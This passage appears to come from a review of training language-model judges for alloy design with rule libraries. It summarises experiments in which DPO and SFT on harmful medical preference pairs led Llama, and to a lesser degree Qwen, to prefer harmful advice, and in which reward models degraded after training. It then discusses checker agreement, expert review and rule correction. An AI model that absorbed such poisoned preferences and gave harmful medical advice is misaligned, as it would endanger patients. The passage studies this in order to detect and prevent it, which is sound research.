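| Qwen3-8B | 22.5 | 46.3, 47.4 | 30.0, 30.9 | 91.5, 95.7 |

DPO made Llama prefer the harmful answer in most pairs, but it moved Qwen by only about 8 points. The paper doesn't test why, but it reports that DPO changed Qwen's internal representations far less than Llama's. The average angle between the representations of sound and harmful answers started at 19° in both models and grew to more than 50° in Llama, but only to about 26° in Qwen.

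SFT on the same harmful answers moved Qwen by about 24 points, so the model was not immune to the harmful content. After DPO on medical pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in only 23% of the medical test pairs, so it had not learned the wrong preference even within that field. The DPO run may have been too short or too gentle for this model. Training it for longer would test this.

The measure may also miss part of what Qwen learned, because DPO can separate two long answers with tiny changes to each token's probability. At the β of 0.1 used here, a margin of 1 between answers of about 220 tokens changes the gap between their average log-probabilities per token by less than 0.05. If the sound answer's average started 0.1 higher, it would still be higher after the model had learned a clear preference for the harmful answer. Reporting the margins as well would show whether this happened.

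The wrong preference did not always affect what the language models wrote. On the open-ended questions, the SFT models gave misaligned answers 1.2% to 8% of the time, while the DPO models gave none in 800 attempts. But few of those questions resemble the training data, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would answer a patient.

Even training on a preference unrelated to harm made a reward model worse at telling sound advice from harmful advice. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained a Llama-based reward model to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. The average margin by which it scored sound advice above harmful advice fell from 37 points to 3, and after training it preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs. The politer answers also tended to be longer, more hedged and less specific, which may explain some of these errors.

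These experiments are a worst case for expert rules. Every training pair favoured bad advice, whereas a rule library with one false threshold would still produce mostly sound judgements. An alloy model with a bad corrosion rule is unlikely to start giving dangerous medical advice, but it might misjudge oxidation, where the reasoning is similar. A developer who finds a bad rule should therefore check related properties too. The results also suggest more caution with reward models than with language models trained by DPO. Most of the experiments were single runs, and both reward models came from the same developer.

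### Combining imperfect sources

Requiring several imperfect measures to agree can remove many errors before training. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) did this for summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Existing software for checking whether a summary is true to its source makes many mistakes, so the paper used two programs that work differently. One compares the meanings of the summary and the source, and the other checks whether the source logically supports the summary. Each program picked the better of two summaries, and the pair went into the DPO data only if both picked the same one.

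The two summaries in a pair also had very similar wording. They were often the two most likely versions from the same model, so there was little difference in style for DPO to amplify. The method improved factual consistency in models from 406 million to 7 billion parameters, and the smaller ones became comparable to larger ones. These gains were measured automatically rather than checked by people.

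Keeping only the pairs on which two checkers agree reduces the error rate if the checkers don't always make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker is wrong on 20% of pairs. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of the data, with an error rate of 4/68, or about 6%. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair, and the error rate stays at 20%.

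For MaterEval, requiring GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to agree would catch some misreadings but not a bad rule, because both models get the same rules. A better check would be to build two rule libraries from separate sets of papers and compare the resulting scores, though both sets could still repeat the same popular formula. Another drawback of filtering is that the discarded pairs are probably the difficult cases from which the student has the most to learn.

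### Checking the rules

Expert review takes the least time when experts check the rules directly. The 1,732 quiz items restate the contents of MaterEval's library, so their number roughly indicates its size. At three minutes each, a metallurgist could check them all in about 87 hours. Checking the 47,472 assessments at the same speed would take about 2,400 hours, and the reviewer would see the same mistakes repeatedly.

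A reviewer should record where a rule applies as well as whether it is true. An entry for PREN could state that it uses weight percentages, applies to stainless steels and concerns pitting in salty water. Software could then block the calculation for an alloy without chromium. The entry should also name the formula's version and source, because the formula has changed. According to *Development of Thermodynamic Criteria for Determining the Composition of Duplex Stainless Steels*, the original covered only chromium and molybdenum, and later versions added nitrogen, tungsten, copper and other elements.

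*HEA-Bench* does much of this for descriptors. Its calculator gives each value with a unit, a citation and the software version, and its automated tests include published values for known alloys. Such tests would have caught many of the copying errors in HEAPS. But they can't show whether a rule predicts anything useful, since a program can implement a weak rule correctly.

An independent model can audit individual judgements, as one did for the contrasting responses used to train small judges. To catch a bad rule, the auditor needs information that the teacher didn't have. An auditor with the same rule library would probably approve the PREN argument, while one with the metallurgical literature might flag that the alloy contains no chromium. Auditing works best for misapplied rules and arithmetic mistakes, because these errors are visible in the teacher's reasoning.

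Experiments are the strongest check, and some of the data already exist. Researchers could test the students' phase judgements directly against the 7,784 alloys in *hea-bench*. Corrosion judgements are harder to test. Nyby and colleagues collected 1,274 measurements from 85 publications, but only 27 of the 810 pitting results are for high-entropy alloys.

A laboratory could still expose a badly wrong rule with a few new experiments if it tested the alloys whose scores with and without the rule differ most, as GPT-5's two scores did in the corrosion case. Suppose a student's scores are meant to be probabilities of success, and it gives ten such alloys about 0.85 each. If those scores were accurate, the chance of five or fewer successes would be about 1%. A result that poor would be good reason to distrust the rule, even though ten alloys are too few to measure the student's overall accuracy.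 Yu and colleagues leave experimental feedback to future work.

### When a rule changes

Correcting a rule is much easier in a retrieval system, where someone only has to edit the entry, than in a trained model, where the old rule is spread across the parameters and no one can simply delete it.

To correct one of MaterEval's corrosion rules, a developer would have to

1. find the informed judgements that used the rule, among 7,912 training assessments and 1,000 preference pairs for corrosion,
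2. have the teacher write them again with the corrected rule,
3. replace any quiz items that restate the old rule,
4. repeat SFT and DPO from the original model, and
5. produce new reference scores for the test.

The developer can keep the blind guesses, because the teacher wrote them without the rules. Recording the rules behind each judgement would make the first step much faster. Training the existing student further on corrected examples would take less compute than starting again, but it might leave traces of the old rule or damage related knowledge, as Kaplan and colleagues found when they taught a model new facts. If the mistake is in a descriptor that software adds to the prompt, the developer must also correct the software, or the retrained student will keep receiving the wrong number.

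With retrieval, a bad rule still misleads every judgement until someone notices it, but it is easier to find because anyone can read it in the prompt.

A laboratory could combine the two approaches by training the student on well-established rules and putting recent corrections in its prompt. This would work only if the student followed the prompt over its training when the two conflicted. Yu and colleagues did not test this, but a laboratory could tell the trained student to ignore PREN for alloys without chromium and check whether its scores change.
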